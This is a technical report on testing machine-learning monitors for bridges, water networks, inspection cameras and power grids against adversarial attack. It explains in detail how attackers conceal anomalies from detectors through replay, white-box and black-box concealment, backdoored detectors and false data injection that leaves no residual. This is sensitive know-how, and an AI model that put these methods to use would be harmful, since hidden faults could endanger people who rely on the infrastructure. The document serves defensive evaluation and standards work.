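|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
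| None | 99.51 | 94.81 | 96.98 | 99.60 | 98.47 | 95.88 |
| FGSM | 38.14 | 86.88 | 86.98 | 13.76 | 70.76 | 77.18 |
| BIM | 26.75 | 80.30 | 81.08 | 6.53 | 69.47 | 76.47 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.19 | 25.19 | 25.22 | 0.00 | 25.24 | 55.47 |
| AdvGAN | 71.31 | 91.49 | 93.85 | 41.12 | 83.76 | 84.29 |

An attacker targeting the circle-loss classifier on the bridge would choose Carlini-Wagner, which reduces accuracy to 25.22%, about what guessing among four equally common states would achieve. The same attack leaves accuracy at 55.47% on the frame. Averaging over the four attacks hides this difference, giving 71.8% on the bridge and 73.4% on the frame. A regulator who set a pass mark of 70% on the average would therefore approve both classifiers.

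Even the lowest figure may overstate how well the defence works. An attacker can try all four attacks on each recording and use whichever works, so a recording is safe only if it withstands all four. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports this stricter measure for image models and calls it "ensemble accuracy". For the bridge, it could not exceed 25.22%.

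None of these figures separates hidden damage from other errors, so mistaking one crack for two counts the same as classifying a cracked bridge as sound. Yang and colleagues note that an attacker must alter a recording more to force a particular false label than to cause any error at all. The share of damaged recordings that an attacker could pass off as healthy is therefore probably lower than the 75% error rate suggests. An owner would need to know that share, but the paper does not report it.

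The defence did much better against attackers without access to the model. When the researchers attacked the defended classifiers through substitute models, the worst result was 92.97% on the bridge and 81.88% on the frame, compared with 67.78% and 44.82% without the defence. This is a gain against outsiders, although the researchers did not test an attacker who repeatedly queries the classifier and learns from its outputs. The result is less reassuring for attacks by contractors and other insiders, who may have access to the model.

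### Test attacks that resemble the training attacks

The training mixture contained projected gradient descent, FGSM and Carlini-Wagner attacks, in the proportions 3:1:1 for the bridge and 1:3:1 for the frame. The test reused FGSM and Carlini-Wagner and added BIM, which is nearly the same as projected gradient descent, and AdvGAN. Only AdvGAN was new to the classifier, and it was the weakest of the four: the undefended bridge classifier still scored 71.31% against it. The results therefore provide little evidence about unfamiliar attacks.

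Training on Carlini-Wagner examples did not help the bridge classifier resist that attack. It scored practically the same as the classifier trained only on projected gradient descent, which scored 25.19%. On the frame, the score rose from 25.24% to 55.47%. That improvement could have come from the circle loss or from the Carlini-Wagner examples in the training mixture, and the paper does not test the two separately against this attack.

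The circle loss seems to matter little on the bridge. With the same mixture of attacks but no circle loss, the classifier scored 78.29% under BIM instead of 81.08%. When the researchers applied the loss one layer later, the score fell to 77.78%. They chose the best position from this comparison and reported its score as their main result, so some of the 2.79-point gain may be luck. The researchers do not say whether samples from the same car crossing went into both the training and the validation data. If they did, the classifier was trained on near-copies of its test samples.

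None of the paper's attacks was designed to defeat the circle loss. An adaptive attacker might target the features instead of the final classification, altering a recording from a damaged structure until its features fall inside the healthy group. The researchers also fixed the weight that balances the two parts of the Carlini-Wagner attack, whereas a real attacker could try many values. Nobody knows how far such changes would lower the 25.22% and 55.47%, but they cannot raise either figure, because an attacker can always use the original attack.

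*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of attack can change the measured robustness of an image classifier. The paper tests a form of adversarial training that pairs each real class with a dummy class. The model learns to put attacked images in the dummy class, and in use the software translates the dummy class back into the real one. Ordinary attacks try only to move an image out of its true class, so they tend to push it into the dummy class, where it does no harm. One such model kept 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack, a widely used bundle of four attacks. Its accuracy fell to 29.52% under DAWA, which moves the image away from both the true class and its dummy. DAWA surpassed AutoAttack's result within three steps, whereas AutoAttack had taken 4,900. A standard that prescribed only AutoAttack would have credited the model with about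 twice its actual robustness.

### The choice of budget

Under BIM, the defended bridge classifier scored 90.56% at ε = 0.001, 81.08% at 0.003 and 57.15% at 0.005. The frame classifier's score fell from 85.88% at ε = 0.05 to 54.43% at 0.15. Scores for image models decline similarly. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 46.95% for standard adversarial training at a budget of 8/255, 22.29% at twice that budget and 11.48% at four times.

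A supplier could therefore improve a robustness figure just by choosing a smaller ε. Yang and colleagues had a sensible reason for their choice of ε, since alterations the size of ordinary noise are hard to spot. But an insider who edits stored files can make larger alterations if nobody looks at the plots.

The form of the perturbation budget matters as well as its size. A limit on the change to each reading models an attacker who can alter the whole data stream slightly. An attacker with access to only one accelerometer can change its readings a lot but cannot change those from the other 17. Zhuo, Shardt and Ge (2022) studied this kind of attack on a classifier of industrial process faults in *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*. A bridge classifier that passes at ε = 0.003 may still fail against such an attack.

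The Carlini-Wagner results raise the same issue. The researchers used a version of the attack that measures an alteration by its L2 size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which allows a few large changes if the rest are tiny. They state that every attack kept to the same limit ε, but do not explain how they applied a limit on single readings to this version. This difference in measurement may account for part of the gap between 81.08% and 25.22%. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, measures alterations in three ways, and its developers claim that this exposes failures that a single measure hides. A test for infrastructure would need at least two limits, one for small changes across all sensors and another for large changes at a few.

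### The cost in clean accuracy

With the circle-loss defence, clean accuracy fell from 99.51% to 96.98% on the bridge and from 99.60% to 95.88% on the frame. Errors therefore rose from about 5 to 30 per thousand on the bridge and from about 4 to 41 per thousand on the frame. The comparison slightly favours the undefended classifiers, because their figures include the data on which they were trained. Still, an owner would face the additional errors every day, even if no attack ever came.

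A simple example shows why adversarial training can lower accuracy on clean data. Suppose damage raises a certain reading by 0.002 on average, and an attacker can change each reading by up to 0.003. The reading is a useful clue on clean data, but under attack it can mislead the model, because the attacker can more than cancel the rise. A model trained to withstand the attack learns to ignore the reading, and so does worse on clean data. If most of the evidence of damage consists of many such faint clues, the loss of accuracy will be large.

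The defended classifier can outperform the undefended one when the data are noisy. With random noise of 0.003 on the bridge, the defended classifier scored 97.19% and the undefended one 94.03%. At 0.007, the scores were 86.00% and 69.53%. On the frame, the defended classifier was still behind at a noise level of 0.4 but ahead at 0.6. Sensors on a real bridge are noisy, so an owner should compare the two models at the noise level measured on site.

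*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image models with ordinary ones. The adversarially trained models come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack. Where the network designs matched exactly, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by an average of 4.0 to 14.0 percentage points, depending on the images and the budget. The losses on the bridge and the frame, 2.5 and 3.7 points, are slightly below that range. Theorists disagree about whether the loss is unavoidable. Bunzel cites a proof that it is inherent and other work that claims to reconcile clean and robust accuracy. He found that the gap in clean accuracy has narrowed over the years but has not closed.

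The most robust model in his comparison for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, keeps 75.28% accuracy at a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). It scores 93.6% on clean images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, the best robust accuracy is 62.12% at half that budget. These robust accuracies are well above the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured in 2018. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the figures may not reflect later progress, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a different model in first place on CIFAR-10. Even so, after a decade of work on a problem with far more data and researchers than bridge monitoring has, the best CIFAR-10 model in the comparison still misclassifies about a quarter of attacked images.

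### The shortage of damaged structures

Champneys and colleagues objected to adversarial training because data from damaged structures are scarce, and that scarcity is hard to remedy. Rezazadeh, in a thesis on monitoring composite structures, points out that damaging a structure on purpose is expensive, slow and often impractical. Adversarial training does not make up for the shortage, because a thousand altered copies of a recording from one cracked girder all describe the same crack. Robust models also seem to need more data than ordinary ones, and about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison used additional training images.

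The experiment on the model bridge avoided the objection without answering it, because the researchers could crack their own small bridge, which nobody may do to a bridge in service. Their 270,000 samples also vary less than a reader might expect, since they describe three patterns of cracking in one structure.

One option is to simulate the damage. An engineer builds a finite-element model, which divides the structure into small pieces and calculates how they move together. The engineer then reduces the stiffness of some pieces and computes the resulting vibrations. The network in the plate experiment learned mostly from simulated images. However, a simulation omits things such as worn bearings or loose bolts. Adversarial training on simulated data would protect the AI model against small changes to the simulated signals, but the signals from the real damaged bridge may differ from them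 by much more.

Another reply is to generate artificial sensor data with a generative adversarial network. Developers train two networks against each other until one produces data that the other cannot tell from real data. "Adversarial" here refers to this training method, not to attacks. *Generative adversarial networks with Monte Carlo dropout uncertainty quantification* (2026) applies the method to sensor data from a Hawk T1A aircraft, and *A generative adversarial network optimization method for damage detection and digital twinning* (2025) applies it to the Z24 bridge in Switzerland. Such a network can produce variations on the damage in its training data, but it cannot reliably produce kinds of damage absent from that data.

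Recordings from the Z24 bridge could provide a better test than either reply. Researchers damaged the bridge step by step in 1998, before its demolition, and the recordings have become a common benchmark. Someone could train a model on simulated damage, harden it with adversarial training and then test it against attacks on the recordings of the real damage. Lan and colleagues present both attacks and a defence in their traffic-based case study.

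### Randomised smoothing and the certified radius

All the robust accuracies above depend on which attacks the researchers tried. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, gives a guarantee that covers every attack up to a certain size. The software makes many copies of the input, adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, classifies the copies and reports the most common answer.

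Let p be the probability that a noisy copy receives that answer, with p above one half. The answer then stays the same for every alteration whose L2 size is below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this, so that Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. R is called the certified radius. The formula follows from asking how much harm an alteration of size r can do. It shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r, and in the worst case this lowers the probability of the original answer from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). The answer keeps its majority as long as that value is above one half, which holds exactly when r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). The argument makes no assumption about how the attacker finds the alteration, so knowing the defence does not help.

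Yang and colleagues tested randomised smoothing with σ = 0.003 on the bridge. Accuracy was 97.94% on clean data but fell to 29.23% under the BIM attack and 17.15% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. On the frame, the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced accuracy to zero. These attacks were probably far outside the certified radius, so the results do not show that the smoothing guarantee failed.

This illustrative calculation is not from the paper. With σ = 0.003 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.003 × 2.33, or about 0.007. An attacker who changes each of 320 inputs by 0.003 produces a total change with an L2 norm of 0.003 × √320, or about 0.054, nearly eight times the radius. The certificate would cover an evenly spread change of only about 0.0004 per input.

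Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies received the same answer, the software could conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.99993, which raises the radius to about 0.011, still well short of 0.054. More noise would increase the radius, but covering 0.054 at p = 0.99 takes a σ of about 0.023, and the undefended bridge classifier's accuracy had fallen to 69.53% at σ = 0.007. Developers can train a model to tolerate more noise, but only until the noise also hides the damage. The problem grows with the number of inputs. Changing each of the frame's 1,640 inputs by 0.1 produces a change with an L2 size of about 4, while σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99 certify a radius of only 0.23.

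A certificate of this kind would still be more repeatable for a regulator than an attack test. Two laboratories that compute the share of test recordings classified correctly with at least a given radius should get nearly the same result, however skilled their staff are at attacking models. The rule would have to fix the confidence level, because the software only estimates p from a sample. Yang and colleagues accepted a failure probability of 0.1, which is too high for a decision about keeping a bridge open. The rule would also have to count only correct answers, since a model can be certifiably stable in classifying a cracked bridge as sound.

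Certifying every sample from the model bridge would take about 41 million classifications per second of monitoring, because the bridge produces about 410 samples a second, at 20 readings per sample, and each certificate requires classifying 100,000 noisy copies. An owner could instead certify a few samples from each vehicle crossing, provided that the attacker cannot predict which ones.

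## Input screening tested on water networks and inspection images

Input screening checks data before it reaches the model and, unlike adversarial training, leaves the model unchanged. In tests on water networks, attackers who could alter every reading before it reached the screening software hid most of the anomalies the software would otherwise have caught. The attacker was much less successful in a later test with realistic network traffic.

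### What each kind of screening can notice

The simplest screen is a range check, which would flag a reading of 200 metres of head from a pressure sensor that normally reads between 30 and 60. Plausibility checks add rules about change over time, such as how fast a tank of a given size can empty. These checks catch broken sensors and careless forgeries, but they miss any false value that stays within the limits, including readings replayed from last week.

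A filter alters the data instead of rejecting it. Averaging neighbouring readings removes rapid fluctuations and any attack that depends on them. But a slow false drift passes through, and the filter may smooth away the brief pressure drop caused by a real pipe burst. An attacker who knows the filter can also allow for it when designing the attack, as Athalye and colleagues did with image filters.

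Learned anomaly detectors use a record of normal operation to model how readings from many sensors usually relate, and they raise an alarm when new readings do not fit. They can detect a value that is ordinary for its own sensor but inconsistent with the others, though not false readings that match the usual relations.

Cryptographic authentication checks where a reading came from. The sensor and the receiver share a secret key, which the sensor uses to compute a short code from each reading and a running counter. The receiver repeats the calculation, and the codes differ if someone changed the reading on the way. If someone resends an old message, its counter is out of date. The code does not show whether the sensor measured what it was meant to measure. A person who warms a temperature sensor with a lamp, or moves an accelerometer to a stiffer part of the deck, produces a false reading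 with a valid code.

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) accepts that authenticating every sensor would stop its attacks on messages in transit, but would also impair normal operation. An intruder in the computer that stores the readings or runs the detector could still alter the readings after the receiver has authenticated them. Many plants also depend on decades-old devices that do not support authentication. *Security Aspects of Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Erba, 2023) concludes that owners often cannot deploy even modern industrial protocols securely.

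Authentication has the advantage of being simple for a regulator to test. An inspector can have a technician change one message on the network and see whether the receiver rejects it, and two inspectors should get the same result.

### A detector that rebuilds its input

The detector in the 2019 study is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its developers train it only on readings from normal operation. Let r₁ to rₙ be the readings from n sensors at one moment and v₁ to vₙ the network's reproduction of them. The reconstruction error is

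E = (1/n) Σᵢ (rᵢ − vᵢ)²

The software reports an attack when the error E, averaged over the last few time steps, exceeds a threshold θ. The developers set θ so that 99.5% of the errors on the training data fall below it. Normally, water flows in the pipe behind a running pump. A running pump with no flow hardly ever occurs in the training data, so the network reproduces that combination badly and E rises.

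This design needs no examples of damage or attack, which suits infrastructure, where such examples are scarce. Erba and colleagues point out that it also rules out the usual form of adversarial training, because the developers have no attacked examples to label.

### Concealment on two water networks

The tests used two datasets. BATADAL comes from a simulated distribution network and records 43 variables (tank levels, pressures, flows and the states of pumps and valves) every 15 minutes, with 14 attacks. WADI comes from a physical test bed in Singapore with real tanks, pumps and valves, and records 82 sensors every second, with 15 attacks over two days. The attacks in both datasets disturb the process itself. A leak in an ageing main would also disturb flows and pressures, so an attacker trying to hide a leak would face much the same task as one trying to hide these attacks.

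Without concealment, the detector's recall, the share of time steps under attack that it flagged, was 60% on BATADAL and 68% on WADI. Its accuracy was much higher, at 93% and 97%, because most time steps were normal and it classified nearly all of those correctly. A detector could therefore pass a test based on accuracy despite missing 40% of the time steps under attack on BATADAL and 32% on WADI.

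The attacker in these tests has access to the network between the local controllers and the control room. The water stays in its abnormal state while the attacker sends altered readings to the detector, using one of three methods. In a replay, the attacker resends readings from an earlier, normal period. The white-box attacker knows the detector and its threshold θ, and repeatedly adjusts the reading that the detector reproduces worst until E falls below θ. The black-box attacker knows only the general type of detector and never queries it. This attacker records normal traffic and trains a separate autoencoder that turns abnormal readings into normal-looking ones.

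The table gives the detector's recall, first against an attacker who could alter all the readings and then against one who could read everything but alter only the readings from one controller.

| Concealment | BATADAL, all readings | WADI, all readings | BATADAL, one controller | WADI, one controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Replay | 0 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
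| White-box | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Black-box | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

This is mostly because the detector checks whether readings look like normal operation. A complete replay consists of readings recorded during normal operation, so it looks normal, but a partial replay can clash with the live readings around it. On BATADAL, replaying readings from hand-picked groups of sensors raised recall above 0.60 until the attacker controlled 40 of the 43 sensors. Replaying one controller's readings lowered recall instead, perhaps because those readings depend mainly on one another.

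The white-box attacker needed to change the readings of only four of WADI's 82 sensors to cut recall to 0.12. E squares each difference, so one reading that is off by 10 units adds as much to E as 100 readings that are off by one. An anomaly that shows up strongly at a few sensors therefore disappears from E once the attacker corrects those readings.

The black-box attack still reduced recall to 0.22 on BATADAL and 0.24 on WADI with only 5% of the normal data, which for WADI meant 16 hours of recording. An attacker who could read and alter only one controller's data reduced recall only to 0.39 on BATADAL and 0.45 on WADI.

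The researchers also ran the detector live on the Singapore test bed and disturbed the process five times. It caught four of the disturbances. When they repeated the test with concealment of all readings, it caught none, whether they used the white-box or the black-box method. The black-box method took about 5 milliseconds per time step, well within the 10 seconds between sensor reports.

### Cruder attacks on other detectors

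Detectors that do not use neural networks can also fail. In *No Need to Know Physics*, an early version of their work, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) deceived three of four such detectors with false signals that a person would recognise on a plot, such as a constant value. *Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2022), the published version, extends the test to six detectors and examines which properties of the data each one checks.

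The researchers distinguish three properties of sensor readings. Readings taken at the same moment should agree with one another (spatial consistency), each reading should follow plausibly from the one before (temporal consistency), and each sensor should keep its usual average and spread (statistical consistency). They built an attack to violate each property. Replaying old readings from only some sensors breaks the agreement between sensors, replaying old readings in shuffled order breaks the sequence, and freezing a sensor at its last value removes its spread. A detector that raises no alarm during one of these attacks is not checking the corresponding property properly.

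The three attacks require no knowledge of the detector or the process, yet the six detectors were generally susceptible to them, and recall fell to zero in some cases. Against each detector, at least one of the three worked better than the attacks from earlier papers. A simple rule that flags any sensor whose readings have stopped varying would catch the frozen values, so an owner with a learned detector should keep rule-based checks as well.

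Erba combines several detectors into an ensemble, which resisted all the concealment attacks he tried and still found the original anomalies. Those attacks were either general or aimed at other detectors. Detectors that passed such tests have often been evaded later, as Carlini and Wagner did with ten image detectors. *White-box Concealment Attacks Against Anomaly Detectors for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2023) reported that an attacker with full knowledge could completely evade a wide range of detectors while altering fewer samples than black-box attacks needed. No test has yet shown whether the ensemble would withstand an attack designed for it.

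A learned detector can also be poisoned through its own training data. In *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023) planted a backdoor in an autoencoder detector. When triggered, the backdoor lowered the detector's recall by 0.477.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems*, Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues (2025) extended the range of targets to detectors that learn from labelled attacks. They used a virtual chlorination plant in which hot water stands in for chlorine. They reduced accuracy both by swapping training labels and by making gradient-based changes to the inputs, though the size of the reduction varied with the type of model. They did not test any defences.

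### Attacks sent over an emulated network

Most of these results come from editing recorded data, which is unrealistically easy for the attacker because every reading is available at once and nothing goes wrong in transit. *On Practical Realization of Evasion Attacks for Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Murillo and colleagues, 2024) tested concealment on an emulated network instead. Simulated controllers exchanged messages in a real industrial protocol, and the attacker had to intercept and rewrite them. The water network was the one used in BATADAL, with 39 readings, and the detector was again an autoencoder.

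Concealing an attack often did little to prevent its detection. When an attack on a controller drained a tank, the detector had a recall of 0.86. Replaying old values of that tank's level reduced recall only to 0.85, and the black-box method from 2019, which could alter all the readings, reduced it only to 0.81. In two cases where a tank overflowed, replaying old values raised recall, from 0.35 to 0.47 and from 0.25 to 0.34.

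In another overflow case, concealment reduced recall from 0.25 to 0.05, partly by accident. The attacker re-sent whole network packets for several readings, which caused a software error that froze some of the values. The black-box method reduced recall to 0.11 in the same case.

These results weaken the claim that concealment reliably defeats learned detectors. It is unclear why the black-box method did so much worse in the emulation than on the recorded data. But the emulation models an attacker who has to work in real time, and much of asset management does not. A utility that reviews a year of pressure records to choose which mains to replace gives an intruder in the archive months to alter them. Erba and colleagues dismiss some published attacks as impractical because they require the attacker to know future readings or change stored ones. An intruder in the archive could do both, because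 the later readings are already on file, though comparing the records with an untouched copy would expose the change.

Recall against the black-box method ranged from 0.01 to 0.81 depending on the anomaly, so a test on one or two anomalies would be weak evidence of robustness. The lowest figure comes from an anomaly that the detector missed even without concealment. A standard would have to name a varied set of anomalies and require a minimum recall on each. The test could sensibly limit the attacker to one local controller, because that corresponds to a break-in at one pumping station.

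### Patches in camera images

Camera inspection faces a different attack, the adversarial patch, which changes a small area of the image as much as the attacker likes. For example, a printed sticker beside a crack might stop a model from reporting the crack. Patch defences look for the suspicious area and mask or smooth it before the main model analyses the image.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 such defences at detecting pedestrians under the same conditions, using 94 types of patch and 94,000 images. They scored each defence by average precision, which is 100 for a perfect model and falls when the model misses people or reports people who are not there.

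The patches reduced the undefended models to an average score of 30.74. SAC, which uses a network trained to mark the pixels belonging to a patch, raised the average to 60.88. PAD raised it to 76.12. It finds regions that do not match their surroundings, using SAM, a large general-purpose model that divides images into objects. For the worst combination of patch and model, the score was 20.62 with SAC and 40.99 with PAD.

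All of these patches targeted only the pedestrian model. When the researchers designed patches to defeat the defence as well, the new patches easily bypassed SAC but left PAD largely unaffected. The researchers attribute the difference to SAM's complexity and to PAD's reliance on the meaning of image regions, which make it hard to compute useful gradients for an attack.

That explanation should make an owner cautious, because Athalye and colleagues got around defences that worked by obstructing the gradient. PAD may have a more durable advantage, because a patch that blends into its surroundings may also be less effective at fooling the main model. Zheng and colleagues make that argument for two other defences, Zmask and Jedi, which look for properties that a patch needs in order to work. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations for PAD.

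PAD did worse than many of its rivals on photographs of printed patches, because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them. In an inspection, it might similarly erase the defect that inspectors are looking for, because a crack or a missing bolt also differs from its surroundings. The pedestrian scores don't measure this risk, so an owner would need to test PAD on images of cracks, track or power lines, including clean ones.

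PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image. Processing 500 drone photographs of a bridge would take about four hours, which an owner could accept. The track cameras on the East Coast Main Line cover nearly 1,000 miles a week. At one image per metre, PAD would need about 80 computers running continuously to keep up.

SAC's weakness comes partly from its training data. It scored 4.17 on one kind of patch absent from that data, and 71.29 after Zheng and colleagues retrained it on their larger collection, which also lacked that kind. A supplier's claim about a patch defence therefore means little unless the supplier states which patches were used in training and which were new in the test.

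### False alarms and the threshold

Suppose a utility has 100 sensors that each report once an hour, and its screening software wrongly flags 0.1% of normal readings. The software will raise 100 × 24 × 0.001 = 2.4 false alarms a day, or about 876 a year. If one real attack a year sets off an alarm, staff will have to recognise it among the false ones.

The false-alarm rates in the experiments were no better. During seven hours of normal operation on the Singapore test bed, the detector raised two false alarms of ten minutes each, a rate of about seven a day. In the 2024 emulation, it wrongly flagged between 3% and 9% of normal time steps. Sensors that drift with age cause more false alarms, because the detector compares their readings with outdated statistics. Retraining the detector on recent data removes those alarms but gives an attacker the chance to poison the training data, as NIST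 described.

Operators who receive too many false alarms will probably raise the alarm threshold, which lets an attacker falsify readings by more without being detected. If a sensor's ordinary errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, 0.1% of readings exceed a threshold set 3.1σ above the expected value. To have only one false alarm a month from the 100 sensors, the operators would have to raise the threshold to 4.2σ. A false reading could then be about a third further from the truth without setting off an alarm. Real errors include more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so the threshold would probably have to be higher still.

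The operators could instead require an error to persist before the software raises an alarm, as the autoencoder's averaging does. This removes brief false alarms but delays true ones, and it may miss a short disturbance.

An attacker could also trigger false alarms deliberately. Moradpoor and colleagues cite an experiment on a water-treatment test bed in which attacks increased false alarms by up to 80%. After a few weeks of this, staff might loosen the threshold or stop responding, which would make later attacks easier.

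A standard therefore has to limit both false alarms and missed attacks at a single threshold. Otherwise, a supplier could catch every attack by flagging every input, or avoid false alarms by flagging none. The inspector would also have to check that the system in service uses the tested threshold, since an operator can change it in a minute.

### The case for screening

Screening makes an attack harder even when a determined attacker can defeat it. Without screening, someone who wants to hide a leak may need to falsify only one pressure reading. If a detector compares sensors, the same person may need access to a whole controller, a recording of normal operation and a way to rewrite messages without causing errors. Many insiders who might want to hide a defect, such as a contractor with a password to one system, would not manage this.

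Input screening also catches crude attacks, such as a covered lens or an impossible value, and the documented attacks on other kinds of models have mostly been crude. On most days the software will find faults rather than attacks. Discovering a dead pressure sensor in an hour instead of a month helps a utility even if it is never attacked, which makes the expense easier to justify.

Screening can also leave a record. If the software stores each raw reading with its error and the threshold in force at the time, investigators can run a better detector over the data after a main bursts and look for when the readings stopped agreeing. The owner has to keep this log where someone with access to the monitoring system cannot edit it, for example with a separate company. An inspector needs no skill in attacking models to check that the log exists, that it is complete and that staff followed up the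 alarms in it.

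## Physics-based redundancy and the attacker who knows the physics

The learned detectors on the water networks checked how closely new readings resembled past ones. Physics-based redundancy compares readings with the predictions of a physical model of the asset and raises an alarm when they differ too much. But an attacker with the same model can calculate false readings that match its predictions, as researchers showed for power grids in 2009.

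### The residual, and what counts as a separate check

Engineers call the gap between a measurement and its predicted value the residual. Suppose a water tank has a base of 100 square metres, and each hour 36 cubic metres more water flows in than flows out. The level should rise by 0.36 metres an hour. If the sensor shows a rise of only 0.10 metres, the residual is 0.26 metres. The tank may be leaking 26 cubic metres an hour, the level sensor or a flow meter may be faulty, or someone may have altered a reading. The residual alone cannot identify the cause, but any of them would justify an inspection.

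The same approach works for other assets. A finite-element model of a bridge can predict the strain at each gauge as a lorry of known weight crosses, or the deck's vibration frequencies. In a power grid, circuit laws link the flows on neighbouring lines.

Some developers use physical equations in a different way, to train a neural network. The training loss of such a physics-informed network is

L = L_data + μ · L_physics

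where L_data is the error on the training examples, L_physics measures how badly the network's outputs violate an equation (the equation of motion of a beam, for instance), and μ sets the balance between them. The equation acts only during training. In service, the network turns inputs into outputs like any other network, and nothing compares the result with the equation. An attacker can compute gradients through it as usual. A supplier may still describe the product as physics-based, so a buyer should ask whether a second calculation runs on every new set of readings and can raise an alarm by itself. An owner could compute L_physics on live data, which would make it a check of that kind, although it would depend on the same readings as the network.

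### False readings that satisfy the equations

State estimation in power grids is a physical check of this kind that has been in use for decades. A control centre receives more meter readings than it strictly needs, and software uses the surplus to find readings that do not fit. Let x be the n unknown quantities that describe the state of the grid, z the m meter readings and e the small errors of the meters. In the simplified linear model, known as the DC model,

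z = Hx + e

The matrix H follows from the layout of the network and the electrical properties of its lines. The software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings z. If all meters are equally accurate, this is the least-squares estimate x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz. The software then computes the size of the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, and reports bad data if it exceeds a threshold τ. Engineers choose τ for an acceptable false-alarm rate.

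Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that an attacker can get past this test with errors of any size. The attacker picks the error c that the estimate should contain and adds a = Hc to the readings. The best fit then moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old one. If the true readings passed the test, so do the false ones. Lowering τ does not help, because the attack adds nothing to the residual.

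In a small example, two pipes carry flows x₁ and x₂ and join into one. Sensor 1 measures x₁, sensor 2 measures x₂ and sensor 3 measures the combined flow, so the rows of H are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The true flows are 2 and 3, and the sensors have no errors of their own.

| Error added | Readings | Estimated flows | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 3, 5 | 2, 3 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 3, 3, 5 | 2.67, 2.67 | 0.577 |
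| (1, 0, 1) | 3, 3, 6 | 3, 3 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 0) | 3, 2, 5 | 3, 2 | 0 |

If an attacker adds 1 to sensor 1 alone, the two branches no longer add up to the total. The software spreads the discrepancy equally over all three sensors, so each is off by a third and the residual is √(3 × 1/9) = 0.577. If the attacker also adds 1 to sensor 3, the readings describe a physically possible system in which the first pipe carries 3 units, so no test that uses only these three readings can detect the attack.

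An attacker needs few meters, even on a large network. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in the journal version of their paper, simulated attacks on standard test networks with 9 to 300 buses (the nodes where lines meet). In every network they found a hidden attack that altered only four meters. The largest network has 1,122 meters, and finding the attack took an ordinary computer about 110 milliseconds. An attacker who wants to give one chosen quantity a chosen false value usually needs ten meters. Access to a random set of meters is less reliable. With 30% of the meters, the chance that a hidden attack existed was about 0.6 in the 300-bus network and 0.1 in the 118-bus network.

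The attacker also has to know H, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong requirement. Operators often change the network's configuration by switching lines in and out for maintenance, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are in guarded substations. Experienced operators might also notice something odd that the residual test misses.

### How many sensors the owner must protect

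In the example, an attack leaves no residual only if the error on sensor 3 equals the sum of the errors on sensors 1 and 2. Protecting sensor 3 alone is not enough, because the attacker can still add (1, −1, 0), which moves one unit of reported flow from one pipe to the other and leaves the total correct. Protecting any two sensors stops every hidden attack, because if two of the errors are zero, the third must be zero as well.

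In general, the protected sensors must be able to determine the whole state without the others. Bobba, Rogers and colleagues (2010), in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, showed that protecting such a set of "basic measurements" is both necessary and sufficient. Equivalently, the rows of H for the protected sensors must have rank n, the number of unknowns. *Protection Placement for State Estimation Measurement Data Integrity* (2018) gives the same condition and applies it to several kinds of meter. Liu and colleagues proved a corresponding result for the attacker, who can always carry out a hidden attack by controlling any set of more than m − n meters. The example has three sensors and two unknowns, so controlling any two sensors is enough for a hidden attack.

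To rule out every hidden attack on a grid with N buses, the owner has to protect at least N − 1 measurements. Sanjab, Saad and Başar (2018), in *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks*, worked this out for a 14-bus test network, where the owner must protect 13 of the 17 measurements. In the 300-bus network, the same rule requires the owner to protect about 300 meters, while an attacker needs to compromise only four.

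Owners can protect fewer sensors if they accept a weaker guarantee. On the 14-bus network, Sanjab and colleagues found that protecting three measurements stops every hidden attack that alters fewer than three measurements. This would guard against someone who can tamper with only two meters, but not against an intruder in the computer that collects all the readings. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) gives methods for finding the cheapest set of meters to protect when only certain chosen quantities need to be secure. A bridge owner could likewise protect only the gauges around the members whose failure would bring down a span.

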